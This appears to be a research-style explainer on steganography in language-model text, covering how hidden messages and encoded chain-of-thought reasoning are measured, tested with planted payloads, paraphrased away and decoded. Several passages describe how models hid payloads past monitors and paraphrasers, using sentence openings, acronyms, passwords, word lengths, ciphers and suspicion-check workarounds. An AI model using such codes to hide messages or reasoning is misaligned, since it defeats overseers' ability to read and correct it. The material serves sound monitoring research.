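# Decoding hidden messages in language model text and measuring how much they carry

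## What a hidden message in model text is, and what can be measured

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that onlookers don't notice it. Cryptography scrambles the content of a message but does not hide that the message exists. People have practised steganography with invisible ink and tiny changes to images. A language model could in principle do it with words, because there are nearly always several ways to phrase a sentence, and the choice among them can encode information.

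Hidden messages matter because much of the oversight of AI systems consists of reading what they write. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Messages that only another model can read would lower monitorability. Investigators need different methods to establish whether a strange-looking text contains a message and whether a model acts on that message.

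### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then draws one. This computation runs through a fixed number of layers, and the numbers passed between layers are the model's internal activations. Each step produces thousands of them, and nobody can read them directly as English.

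A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back as text. This is why a chain of thought, the text that a model writes to itself before it answers, is useful. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, points out that the same limit also makes monitoring possible, because long reasoning has to pass through tokens, which people can read.

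Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples so that it imitates them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, the score usually depends on the final answer, so the model isn't directly rewarded for keeping its chain of thought readable.

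### A message of four bits

Suppose someone asks a model for a pancake recipe. The answer can open with any of sixteen stock sentences ("Sure!", "Happy to help.", "Here's a simple one."), and a table assigns each a number from 0 to 15. The model opens with sentence number 11, then gives a good recipe. Another model, which has the table, reads the opening and recovers the number 11. Singling out one item among sixteen takes four yes-or-no questions, so the opening carries log2(16) = 4 bits. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, used this kind of code to test whether rewording a text destroys what it hides.

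The number 11 is the payload and the recipe is the cover text. The model that wrote the recipe is the sender, and the model with the table is the receiver. The choice of opening is a hidden channel, a feature of the text that carries information to some reader while an ordinary reader sees only the plain meaning. An outside reader is a trusted model that is about as capable as the receiver but lacks the table. It can follow the recipe but has no way to work out the number. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) calls this reader the Sentinel. A model that hides something in its own chain of thought for later use is both sender and receiver.

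### Messaging, encoded reasoning and steganographic reasoning

In the pancake example the number 11 existed before the model wrote a word, and the text only transports it. This is hidden messaging.

In encoded reasoning, the model works out a problem in the text, but a human reader cannot follow the real steps. Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025) describe a mild case in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*. They trained a small model by reinforcement learning while an automatic filter penalised certain words in its chain of thought. On a task that required tracking a coin through a series of flips, the model learned to write "R" and "L" in place of "Heads" and "Tails". The letters served the same function in the reasoning as the words they replaced, and the text was not disguised as being about something else.

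*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) defines steganographic reasoning as using a scratchpad to reason about one topic while the text looks as though it reasons about another. For example, a model could write out the solution to an algebra exercise while recording the running total of a different sum in its choice of which words to set in bold. To get each new total, it would have to read the previous one from the formatting.

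An early demonstration by Roger and Greenblatt comes fairly close. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, political questions from invented users whose biographies revealed their politics only indirectly: a year of birth, and whether the user liked the president elected when they were a certain age. To infer whether a user was liberal or conservative, the model first had to work out the election year. Roger and Greenblatt fine-tuned it to open its answer with one of eighteen bland sentences, one for each possible election year, and then give the answer that the user would agree with. It matched the user's views 80% of the time, against 54% for a model trained to answer directly. A model that opened with one of the eighteen sentences at random did no better than the direct one, so the improvement depended on matching the sentence to the year. However, the model stored only one value in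 each answer, using a code that the researchers had taught it.

Evidence that a model has one of these abilities does not establish that it has the others. A model that can hide a given number in a recipe may not be able to compute by writing recipes, and one that reasons in "R" and "L" may not be able to disguise that reasoning as ordinary text. Schulz and colleagues suggest that steganographic reasoning is harder because the model must do more at each token. In messaging, the model writes cover text and encodes a value it already has. In encoded reasoning, it decodes the previous value, advances the computation and encodes the result, but writes no cover text. Steganographic reasoning requires all of this at once. They offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, though it fits their finding that models learn the two simpler skills much more readily than the combination. According to them,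 nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model.

An investigator can also make the opposite mistake, decoding a series of correct intermediate values from a text and concluding that the model relied on writing them to reason. The model may have computed the values internally and then written them down, in which case the text is a message but played no part in the reasoning.

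The terminology varies between papers. Anwar and colleagues use "steganographic" and "encoded" reasoning interchangeably, and Skaf and colleagues count "R" and "L" as steganographic. Schulz's roadmap uses "encoded reasoning" as an umbrella term for steganography, drift into a private language, and concepts too alien for people to follow. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, distinguish encoded reasoning from two other failures, neither of which requires a hidden message. A model may start from its answer and produce plausible reasons for it afterwards, or it may reason in its activations and leave that reasoning out of the text.

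### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an outcome is before one sees it. It is the average of log2(1/p) over all possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because "heads" is usually the right guess, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. In language model text, the next token after "The capital of France is" has very low entropy, but if the next token is equally likely to be any of eight adjectives, its entropy is 3 bits.

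Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable, Y, tells you about another, X. It equals the entropy of X minus the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Suppose Anna tosses a fair coin out of sight and Ben reports the result. If Ben is always right, his report carries 1 bit about the coin, and if he answers at random it carries nothing. If he is right nine times in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after each report, so the report carries 0.53 bits. If he is always wrong, the report again carries 1 bit, because a listener who knows this can reverse every answer. Mutual information is therefore the amount a reader could extract with the right rule, even if nobody has that rule.

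### Four different amounts

The question of how much a text carries has at least four answers, and they can be far apart.

One is the ceiling, the most that any code could carry, which depends on how much freedom the model has in choosing tokens. To estimate it, one adds up the entropy at every token of an answer. Roger and Greenblatt did this for Llama2-7B-Chat, an openly available model from Meta, on a set of everyday requests, and got 783 bits for an average answer of about 1,274 characters. A code that leaves the statistics of the model's wording unchanged cannot carry more than that. (A sender could exceed it by writing gibberish, at the price of looking like gibberish.)

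Much of this room is not available for a hidden message, though. In the discussion under *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025), a commenter observed that a model can call a plan firm, robust, sound, reliable, reasonable, accurate, clear or smart, and that a choice among eight words can carry 3 bits. 1a3orn replied that the words already differ in meaning, since a plan can be reasonable without being robust. Choosing a word to encode bits rather than for its meaning therefore makes the text somewhat worse. The 783 bits also include every choice about what to tell the user, and a sender that has to give a good answer cannot use all of those choices to encode a payload.

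The sender may hide only a tiny fraction of the ceiling. The opening-sentence code hides 4 bits, about half of one percent of the 783-bit ceiling. An investigator can be certain how much was hidden only if they planted the payload themselves.

How much of a hidden message can be recovered depends on the decoder. From the same pancake recipe, the receiver gets 4 bits and the outside reader gets none. Anwar and colleagues make the general point with encryption, which may leave all the information in a text but make it far harder for any reader with limited computing power to use. So the amount a decoder recovers is only a lower bound on what the text carries, and a text may carry a message even if a decoder recovers nothing.

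Another quantity to measure is how much of the payload changes the receiver's behaviour. In the experiment with the election years, eighteen openings can carry up to log2(18), or about 4.2 bits, but the choice of answer depended only on whether the user was liberal or conservative, which is 1 bit at most. A payload may also change nothing, because the receiver ignores it or would have reached the same answer anyway. And a model may act on a payload that no investigator's decoder recovers, so decoding alone cannot show whether the model uses a payload.

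### What a suspicion score leaves out

A common check, easier than measuring any of these, is to have another model rate how suspicious or illegible the text looks. The score reflects how far the text departs from what that model treats as normal, not how much information the text carries. Anwar and colleagues argue that this check can flag text with no hidden message and miss text that has one.

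The pancake recipe would not raise suspicion, and neither did some of the messages in experiments by Schulz and colleagues. A monitoring model scored answers from 1 to 10 for anything that seemed out of place, and several pairings of a model with a code conveyed the payload accurately while averaging 3 or less. In theory, detection can be even harder, because some codes produce output with exactly the same statistics as ordinary text, and inspecting the text alone cannot reveal them.

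The best-known examples of odd text that may be meaningless come from o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, whose chains of thought contain runs like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". 1a3orn lists six possible causes of such language. The words may have drifted into a private shorthand that helps the model think. They would then be encoded reasoning, and deleting them should make the model's results much worse. Or they may be harmless leftovers of training, because reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt a little more likely, including words that had nothing to do with the success. Deleting leftovers should have little or no effect on the model's results. A stretch of meaningless text might also help a model break out of a repetitive line of thought.

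1a3orn doubts that o3 was concealing its thoughts on purpose, because o3 used the word "marinade" 8,344 times as often as human text does on dull science puzzles, but 6,943 times as often on alignment puzzles, where a model would have had more reason to hide its thoughts. The essay *The unintelligibility is ours* raises the possibility that apparent shorthand imitates the look of human shorthand and is not especially efficient. A commenter on the essay attributed o3's repetitions to aimless drift, since an efficient language would hardly need the same word several times in a row.

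Sometimes odd text comes from the way a model is run rather than from its training. The researcher Jozdien found that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 often wrote illegible chains of thought on hard science questions. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the experiment with the same code but a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of chains of thought scoring 7 or more fell from 20% to zero. Correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%, which suggests that the original host had been running the model badly. Jozdien found the rerun convincing but cautioned that illegible text might still help a model reach an answer, even if legible text would have helped it more.

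## Setting up a test with planted messages

If a decoder finds nothing in an odd-looking chain of thought, the text may contain no hidden message, or the decoder may be too weak to find one. The failure alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Investigators therefore start with planted messages, which they hide in the text themselves. Because they know the right answer for every text, they can count how often a decoder finds it before they try the same decoder on text of unknown content.

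However, a model asked to hide a message may not do so. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, asked three small commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to hide short phrases in answers to everyday requests, 7,200 answers in all. Each model then tried to decode its own answers. Separately, a program given the correct phrase tried a fixed list of methods for extracting it from the text. In 168 answers, the program could reconstruct the phrase but the model could not. A test that relied only on the model's decoding would have missed that these answers contained the phrase. The models also recovered 946 phrases that the program could not find. Such a program can therefore confirm that a message is present, but its failure to find one is only weak evidence that the text contains none.

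Sometimes a model's text contains no hidden message even though the model was asked or trained to include one. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested 34 models on hiding number sequences, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 often began its answer with a refusal. It refused and then encoded part of the sequence anyway in only 6 of 644 trials. In the election-year experiment by Roger and Greenblatt, the model failed to learn the code properly in two of six fine-tuning runs. Counting such texts as decoding failures makes the decoder look worse than it is.

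### Choosing the payload

The payload should be random, because a decoder can complete a meaningful one from fragments. Tailor and colleagues edited 58 texts so that the hidden phrase changed by a single letter, then gave them to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini returned the original phrase 44 times and the edited one 4 times. For example, it answered "media molds us" when the edited phrase was "meeia molds us". When the team replaced the whole phrase, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was evidently reading the hidden phrase from the text and then correcting it into likely English, which isn't possible with a random string.

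Random payloads also make it easy to calculate how much a message carries, because a payload of n random bits carries exactly n bits. The phrases in that experiment could be up to 20 characters long, and 20 random lower-case letters would carry about 94 bits. But the phrases came from a list of 412, so to a reader who has the list, each carries at most log2(412), or about 8.7 bits. The problem is worse with Karpov's number sequences, because they go up in equal steps. A rising sequence of eight single digits can start only at 0, 1 or 2, so it carries about 1.6 bits, even though the model has to write eight sentences to encode it.

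A longer payload is harder to guess by luck but also harder to write. A decoder guessing at random gets a 4-bit payload right one time in sixteen, or about 16 times in 256 texts. At 30 bits the odds of a lucky guess are about one in a billion, so a single correct recovery is close to conclusive. In Karpov's test, the first letter of each sentence stood for a digit, using a table shuffled for every trial, and a program read the letters back. The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, got 79% of the digits right in 8-digit sequences, 46% at 10 digits and 12% at 50. No model got an entire sequence right at 16 digits or more. An investigator who tested only long payloads and counted only perfect recoveries would have reported zero, although part of the payload was getting through, so it's better to test several lengths and record partial recoveries as well.

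### Controls

The basic negative control is a set of clean texts, in which the same model answers the same requests without a hidden message. The model should be the same because models differ a lot in how they normally write. Tailor and colleagues used this control when they asked a monitoring model to score how suspicious answers looked. Some of Gemini's answers hid a phrase in the lengths of words, and these scored higher than a clean answer in 98% of pairs (counting ties as half). Others hid it in whether each word began with a letter from the first or second half of the alphabet, and these scored higher in 72% of pairs. A score that could not separate hidden from clean would get 50%.

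To measure a decoder's false alarms, the investigator should mix clean texts in with the others, and neither the decoder nor whoever scores its output should know which are which. The instructions should also allow the decoder to answer that there is no message. Tailor and colleagues told their decoder that every text contained one. That is reasonable for measuring recovery, but it would also encourage the decoder to produce a phrase from a clean text. Blind scoring matters most when a person or a model has to judge whether a garbled output is close enough, because a scorer who knows there is a message will tend to be generous. Using a program to check for exact matches avoids that judgment.

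Another negative control pairs real texts with the wrong message. Tailor and colleagues needed it because they had added six new reading methods to their program after looking at the texts. One method turns each word into a 0 if it has an even number of letters and a 1 if it has an odd number. An answer from Gemini began "That old union was soon made the first", which gives 01110011, the standard computer code for the letter "s", and the rest of the text completed the phrase "serene lakes". The new methods found phrases in 706 answers where the old ones had found nothing, and moved Gemini from last place among the three models to first. But a program that tries many methods, each from several starting points, might find a phrase by chance. So they paired each of 1,500 texts with a phrase that belonged to a different text and ran the six methods again. The program found no matches, which puts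 the rate of chance matches for phrases like these below roughly 0.2%. A message of one or two letters would match by chance far more often.

A positive control is a message so easy that any working decoder should read it. When the answers contained the phrase written out in a standard computer notation, all three models recovered nearly every one. On 158 answers that hid the phrase in word lengths, Gemini recovered 157 phrases, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 only one. The two weaker decoders had read the easy messages, so their low scores evidently came from this way of hiding the phrase and not from a general inability to decode.

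A test of hidden reasoning needs a further control, because the model may not need the text at all. Karpov gave models a problem to solve covertly while they answered an unrelated question. A model succeeded only if it got the hidden answer right without alerting a monitor. It also had to fail the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it first wrote 400 full stops, which allowed extra computation but gave it nowhere to write down steps. No model succeeded on more than 11% of the problems in any task. Claude Opus 4.6 did better writing full stops than reasoning covertly on 128 problems, and worse on none. Testing only planted messages would have produced much more alarming results, because several models could hide a sequence they were given.

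Clean texts are easy to obtain in a planted test because the investigator decides which texts get a message. Clean examples of real chains of thought are much harder to obtain. Anwar and colleagues point out that the search for a clean reference set is circular, because an investigator must already know which chains of thought hide something. The false-alarm rate from planted tests is therefore only a guide to how often a decoder will raise false alarms on a model's own reasoning.

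### What the decoder is told

The investigator should write down in advance what information each participant has, because the results depend heavily on it. In the experiments by Tailor and colleagues, the sender had the user's request, the phrase to hide and the encoding rule. The decoder had the request, the sender's answer and the rule, along with the information that the phrase had one to four words and at most 20 characters. The monitoring model received only the request and the answer.

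Even the rule left a lot unspecified. For example, it might require the sender to convert the phrase to binary without specifying how the zeros and ones should appear in the text. Gemini recovered 331 of its 400 phrases under this rule, while the original version of the checking program, which looked for literal zeros and ones, found none. Tailor and colleagues treat the findings from their six later methods as exploratory because they chose those methods after seeing the data. The same caution applies to any decoder that an investigator keeps adjusting until it finds something. Investigators don't have the rule for a real chain of thought, so a decoder that has the rule shows what is recoverable in favourable conditions.

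### Roger and Greenblatt's experiment

This way of testing goes back to Roger and Greenblatt, who wanted to know how much of a hidden message survives when another model rewords the text. They could not study this by collecting messages from ordinary models, because earlier experiments suggested that the models of the time did not depend on exact phrasing when they reasoned. Instead they built the strongest codes they could and measured what was left after rewording. Each trial had four steps:

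1. An encoder answers a request and hides a random string of bits in the answer.
2. A paraphraser rewrites the answer, keeping its meaning and changing its wording.
3. A decoder that has the code tries to recover the string from the rewritten answer.
4. A judge scores the quality of the answer before and after rewriting.

Without the quality score, an encoder could succeed by writing gibberish that carries a large payload, and a paraphraser could succeed by deleting everything. Roger and Greenblatt also scored answers with no hidden message, to measure how much hiding one lowered quality.

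They tried three kinds of code. The first nudged the probabilities of particular tokens, a technique borrowed from watermarking, which marks text so that it can later be identified as machine-written. This required direct access to the model's probabilities, so they used Llama2-7B-Chat. The second kind used simple instructions: the model opened with a stock sentence chosen by the 4-bit code, or stated an age between 0 and 63, which carries 6 bits. To decode a reworded opening, a small language model picked the stock sentence closest to it in meaning. In the third kind, GPT-3.5-Turbo or the stronger GPT-4 received a random six-character string, which carries 30 bits, and hid it so that a copy of the model could find it. The model either hid the string directly, usually as an acronym or a name, or first worked out a scheme in private notes.

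The requests came from two datasets. The 256 items from AlpacaEval are everyday instructions, many of them open-ended, which leaves a lot of room to hide messages. The 254 items from AQUA-RAT are mathematics questions that benefit from step-by-step working, and Roger and Greenblatt expected these to be easier to reword without loss. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the score was the share it preferred to a reference answer. On the mathematics questions, it judged only the quality of the working and not whether the final answer was correct, since the final answer is too easy to preserve when rewording.

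Both paraphrasers were versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo. The plain one received only the answer and was told to keep all the information in it. The context-aware one also received the request and was told to keep only what was relevant to it. For example, if a chatbot's stated age encodes the hidden message, the plain paraphraser should keep the age because it is information. In an answer about exercise, the age is irrelevant, so the context-aware paraphraser's instructions favor dropping it. The researchers deliberately chose a paraphraser weaker than GPT-4 because a model able to read the hidden message might also preserve it.

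### What survived the rewording

Before rewording, some codes carried several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. After rewording, the codes almost always carried less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text (roughly a thousand characters). Only the codes in which the model hid a six-character string still carried more than 1 bit, and these also damaged the answers most.

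Messages survived paraphrasing when they were hidden in names or passwords, which a paraphraser can hardly change without risking the meaning. The model set one story in a town called NNOLMH and, in another answer, suggested 6JUSHQ as a password. The paraphraser kept both. These strings look odd, so Roger and Greenblatt also tried penalising answers that a model rated as suspicious. But an encoder can run the same check and send an answer with no hidden message whenever the encoded one looks too strange. With that precaution, the acronym code still got an average of 2 bits per answer through the paraphraser and escaped the penalty.

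The average is a little misleading for these codes. With a 30-bit payload, an average of two bits per answer means that about one answer in twelve carries the complete message and the others carry nothing. A low average is reassuring if the goal is to stop a long hidden calculation, because most of the steps would be lost, but not if the goal is to stop a single password from leaking, because one complete message is enough to leak it.

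Roger and Greenblatt counted a message as received only if every bit was recovered correctly. This tends to underestimate how much information gets through, but two other estimates gave similar results. One of them gives credit for partly correct strings. On 256 random 30-bit messages, it gave 0.1 bits when there was no information to find, so an estimate that small from this method could be noise.

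Rewording also reduced the AlpacaEval quality score of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers by 8%, even when they contained no hidden message. On the mathematics questions, the loss was very small compared with the difference in quality between the two models. That raised the suspicion that the context-aware paraphraser was ignoring GPT-4's work and answering the question again, which would destroy any message but defeat the purpose of using a stronger model. To check, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write new working itself, in one version with GPT-4's final answer as a hint. The paraphrases scored better than GPT-3.5's new working and kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage.

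### Errors in both directions

These figures are meant as an upper bound on how much information a model could hide from a paraphraser, but the bound holds only if the investigators' codes are at least as good as the model's.

Programs that plant messages were probably much better at hiding them than the models of 2023 were. A program can call a language model many times, use mathematical functions that a model could not compute internally, and rely on a code that sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. People can also spend hundreds of hours refining the program. A model hiding something in its own chain of thought has only a fixed number of layers for each token and has to arrive at a code without help, so in this respect the test overstates the risk.

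The experiment could also understate the problem. A later model, after long reinforcement learning, might find codes that exploit regularities of language that no human has noticed. The models in the experiment were also fairly close in ability. A sender far more capable than any model trusted to paraphrase its text can hide information in choices that the paraphraser can't safely change. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of two function calls in a program, whose order might carry a message. A weak paraphraser may not be able to tell whether swapping them would break the code. Tailor and colleagues made this worry more concrete when they found that Gemini hid binary digits in word lengths, which its instructions had never mentioned. They had supplied the rule but at first failed to anticipate how the model would apply it.

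### Rewording revisited

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so the 2023 results are a poor guide to how much a current model could hide. The method has remained more useful. Karpov and Tailor and colleagues used planted messages to test newer senders and decoders, and Anwar and colleagues returned to the question of rewording.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, to summarise loan applications and hide one bit in each summary: whether the applicant was English or Welsh. In this artificial setting, the lender accepted every English applicant and rejected every Welsh one. The same model then read the summary and predicted the decision. They planted six codes, two each in formatting, wording and content. With the original summaries, every prediction was correct. They then reworded the summaries with a mild paraphraser and with an aggressive one instructed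 to disrupt every feature that could hide a code.

| Where the bit was hidden | Correct after mild rewording | Correct after aggressive rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Upper- or lower-case headings | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or invented risk categories | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

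Guessing gives 50%, so the mild paraphraser fully removed only one of the six codes. The aggressive paraphraser worked better on the formatting and wording codes, but 38% is worse than guessing, so the predictions still carried some information. Neither paraphraser had much effect on the codes in the content, as expected, because a paraphraser that keeps the meaning also keeps any message that is part of it.

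The aggressive paraphraser removed facts from the summaries as well as disrupting the codes. A separate model, trained only on summaries with no hidden messages, predicted decisions from 2,000 clean summaries before and after paraphrasing. Its accuracy on applicants who should be rejected fell from 67% to 59%. The paraphraser had blurred or dropped exact figures, for example changing $11,457 to "more than $11,000", and some of the lost details counted against the applicant. Part of the fall in accuracy in the table may therefore come from lost facts rather than a broken code.

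These results are consistent with the earlier finding of less than 2 bits per answer, because each summary hid only one bit. But Roger and Greenblatt's most successful codes usually failed to transmit their message, whereas the bit in the last row of the table was transmitted successfully every time and determined whether the applicant got the loan.

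## Asking other models to decode the text

The most direct way to find out what a suspicious text hides is to ask another model to decode it. This takes few resources and needs no access to the sender's internals. But language models nearly always produce some answer, so the message a decoder reports may come from the text or from guesswork.

It helps to ask the decoder for a rule as well as a message. The investigator first splits the suspected texts into two sets and gives the decoder only the first. The decoder has to provide the hidden messages and the exact rule for reading them, such as "take the first letter of each sentence". The investigator then applies that rule, unchanged, to the second set and to some clean texts. A real rule should produce correct messages from the second set and nonsense from the clean texts.

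A correct message alone doesn't show that the decoder has the right rule. Gemini, for example, tends to turn "meeia molds us" back into "media molds us". Tailor and colleagues also had models spell out phrases in the first letters of either every sentence or every other sentence. In 294 of the 2,400 answers, the decoder returned the right phrase even though some letters were in the wrong places.

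A program should apply the rule wherever possible, because models can be surprisingly bad at it. Tailor and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini twelve texts that hid a phrase in odd and even word lengths, explained the method, and marked where each message began and ended. Neither model wrote out the zeros and ones correctly for any text. When the team supplied the correct digits, GPT turned all twelve into the right phrase and Claude eleven. An investigator who had asked either model to test this rule on new texts would have rejected a correct rule.

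### What to give the decoder

A hint about the code can make a large difference. In Karpov's test, senders hid digits in the first letters of sentences, and a monitoring model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each answer contained anything hidden. The monitor saw only the answer and the question it was supposed to address. For the three leading senders Karpov examined this way, the monitor missed at least 88% of the encoded answers in every group. When Claude Opus 4.5 encoded sequences of single digits, the monitor caught about 1% of the answers, although Opus got 97% of the numbers right.

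In the experiments by Tailor and colleagues, the decoders had the rule. Each model was tested on 400 answers that hid a phrase in the first letters of their sentences. Gemini recovered 395 phrases, Claude 316 and GPT 243. These results are only loosely comparable with those for Karpov's monitor, since the models, messages and instructions all differed. But reading the first letter of each sentence is not hard for a model that has the rule.

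Tailor and colleagues also measured directly how much a hint helps. They took 72 texts in which Gemini had hidden phrases using six methods that the original instructions did not spell out. Claude recovered 5 of the 72 phrases with those instructions and 57 when it was also told how to extract the symbols. GPT went from 16 to 30, gaining 22 phrases and losing 8 it had read before. These hints were better than any a real investigation could supply, because the researchers had used the known phrase to locate the message in the text.

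More texts should also help if the sender uses the same rule throughout, because each text eliminates some possible rules. The most recent evidence comes from a related problem, working out a language's grammar. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) gave models sentences in 127 languages with English translations and asked about each language's grammar. In one version, a cipher disguised the foreign sentences. Google's Gemma 4 identified the language 64% of the time without the cipher and never with it. Increasing the number of sentence pairs from 16 to 128 then raised its accuracy on the grammar questions by 2.8 percentage points, and that of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 by 2.3. These gains are small for eight times as much text, although working out a grammar is not the same as decoding a message.

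The same experiment gives an idea of how much context helps. With 128 pairs, removing the English side lowered Gemma's score by 4.3 points and Qwen's by 3.5. Shuffling the pairs, so that each sentence came with the wrong translation, lowered the scores by 5.3 and 6.1 points. The models could use the English even though they had not worked out the cipher, and they did worse with wrong translations than with no translations.

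For a suspicious chain of thought, the original task can serve as the translation, since it indicates what the text is probably about. But a decoder given the task may solve it and present its own answer as decoded text. The investigator should also run the decoder on the task alone, and credit the text only with the improvement over that result.

### More room to reason

Anwar and colleagues tested whether a decoder does better when it reasons for longer. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to track a coin through a series of flips while writing "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Two decoders without this training, the same 3-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter version, then had to work out the coin's final side from the trained model's chain of thought. To stop a decoder from finishing early, the researchers kept adding the word "Wait" to its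 reasoning until it had used a set number of tokens. GPT-5-mini checked whether the decoder had explicitly worked out what the codewords meant.

Both readers recovered the codebook more often as their token budget grew. Their answers also improved relative to the trained model's, so the extra decoding was useful. Failure on a small budget is therefore weak evidence that a text can't be decoded, and an investigator should try several budgets before giving up.

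This code was easy to break, however. The problem specifies when the coin turns over, so a word that changes at exactly those points very likely names its side. A reader who notices this has only two possible codebooks to choose from, so a guess is right half the time. The instructions also told the readers to decode any codewords and not to solve the problem from scratch. The prompt had a slot for a one-line description of the reasoning style, and one of the available descriptions reveals that Sun and Moon replace heads and tails. If the readers received that line, they had very little left to work out. The result supports giving decoders more room to reason, but it doesn't show how much room a harder code would need.

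### Readers from the sender's own family

In another experiment by Anwar and colleagues, the newest available model was not the best decoder. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a substitution cipher that replaces pairs of letters with other pairs, so that "th" becomes "gx" and "he" becomes "jf". The model had to solve a programming problem while secretly making the program misbehave on one particular input. Other models then read the enciphered reasoning and tried to name that input. The researchers left out any text in which the secret input appeared word for word.

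The table gives the percentage of secrets each reader recovered. "Sender" is the fine-tuned model reading its own text, and the rows show how many examples the researchers trained it on.

| Training examples | Sender | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49 | 52 | 50 | 33 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 81 | 74 | 71 | 42 | 51 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 87 | 92 | 46 | 51 |
| 5,000 | 87 | 80 | 71 | 30 | 41 |
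| 6,000 | 24 | 25 | 27 | 0 | 15 |

Without the reasoning, no reader named more than 11% of the secrets, and most named almost none. The two GPT-4.1 readers beat both GPT-5 readers in every row, and in some rows they also beat the sender. The last row is unusual because even the sender recovered only about a quarter of the secrets from its own text, which makes GPT-5's zero there less striking.

Anwar and colleagues offer two explanations. Models from the same family may split text into tokens the same way, or have learned similar internal representations, which would make one model's cipher easier for others in the family to read. Alternatively, the newer models may not have attempted the task. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini often returned an empty reply to the enciphered text, even when the prompt described the task as decoding, and the researchers suspect that safety training had taught these models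 to avoid obfuscated material.

If the first explanation is right, investigators should use decoders from the sender's model family. If the second is right, GPT-5's scores partly reflect its willingness to answer, and a version without that restriction might do much better. Scoring the non-empty replies separately would help show which explanation is right.

It is also unclear whether the successful readers broke the cipher. It left numbers unchanged, and the secrets consisted largely of numbers, such as "n=10, k=1234567" followed by a list of ones and zeros. A reader might have pieced the secret together from the digits without understanding the words around them. Anwar and colleagues saw something similar with a simpler cipher. A model answering arithmetic problems could use enciphered working almost as well as the original working, because the digits were unchanged. An investigator can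 check whether a reader has worked out the rule by asking for it and testing it on a sentence without numbers.

### Reading a code and reasoning in one

Models have been able to solve simple ciphers for some time. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Noever in which models such as GPT-4 unscrambled 77% of low-complexity ciphers.

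Two papers from 2025 tested how well models can use codes themselves. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, Zolkowski and colleagues asked models to pass hidden messages past a monitor and, separately, to reason covertly while navigating a simple maze. According to Karpov's summary, they found evidence that models could pass messages when prompted, but the maze test was evidence against their being able to reason covertly. *All Code, No Thought*, by Guo and colleagues, tested ten models on 28 ciphers. Karpov takes the results as strong evidence that models at the time could reason without losing accuracy only in trivial ciphers. Anwar and colleagues give a slightly more favorable reading of the two papers, which is that models could reason in simple codes when told to but did worse as the codes became more complex. On either reading, a decoder's success with a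 text is not evidence that the sender could reason in the same code.

These models are now old, and newer models have been only partly tested. Karpov included models as recent as Claude Opus 4.7, which refused to hide messages and returned empty answers. Tailor and colleagues tested small, fast models from 2025 and 2026, using the phrases and encoding prompt from Zolkowski and colleagues. These newer results probably understate what the strongest current models could decode.

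### Accidental decodings

Decoders also produce messages that are wrong. In *Rashid* (2026), a language model received enciphered text in several languages and had to name the language, identify the cipher, decipher the text and translate it. It consistently guessed English when the text was in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French. Its deciphered texts scored close to random, below 5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the correct text on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores were no better when the model had guessed the language correctly, as it often did for Polish.

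Those errors were easy to spot because the researchers had the original text. A wrong decoding rule that produces the right secret by luck is harder to spot. An 8-bit secret has 256 possible values, so a wrong rule will produce the right one about one time in 256. A decoder that tries 1,000 wrong rules will get about four accidental matches on average, and has a 98% chance of getting at least one. If the secret is 32 bits long, it has about 4.3 billion possible values, and the same search has roughly one chance in four million of producing an accidental match.

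The standard correction is to multiply the chance of a lucky match by the number of rules tried. In bits, this means subtracting log2 of that number from the evidence. For 1,000 rules, the correction is about 10 bits, so an 8-bit match leaves no evidence, while a 32-bit match leaves about 22 bits.

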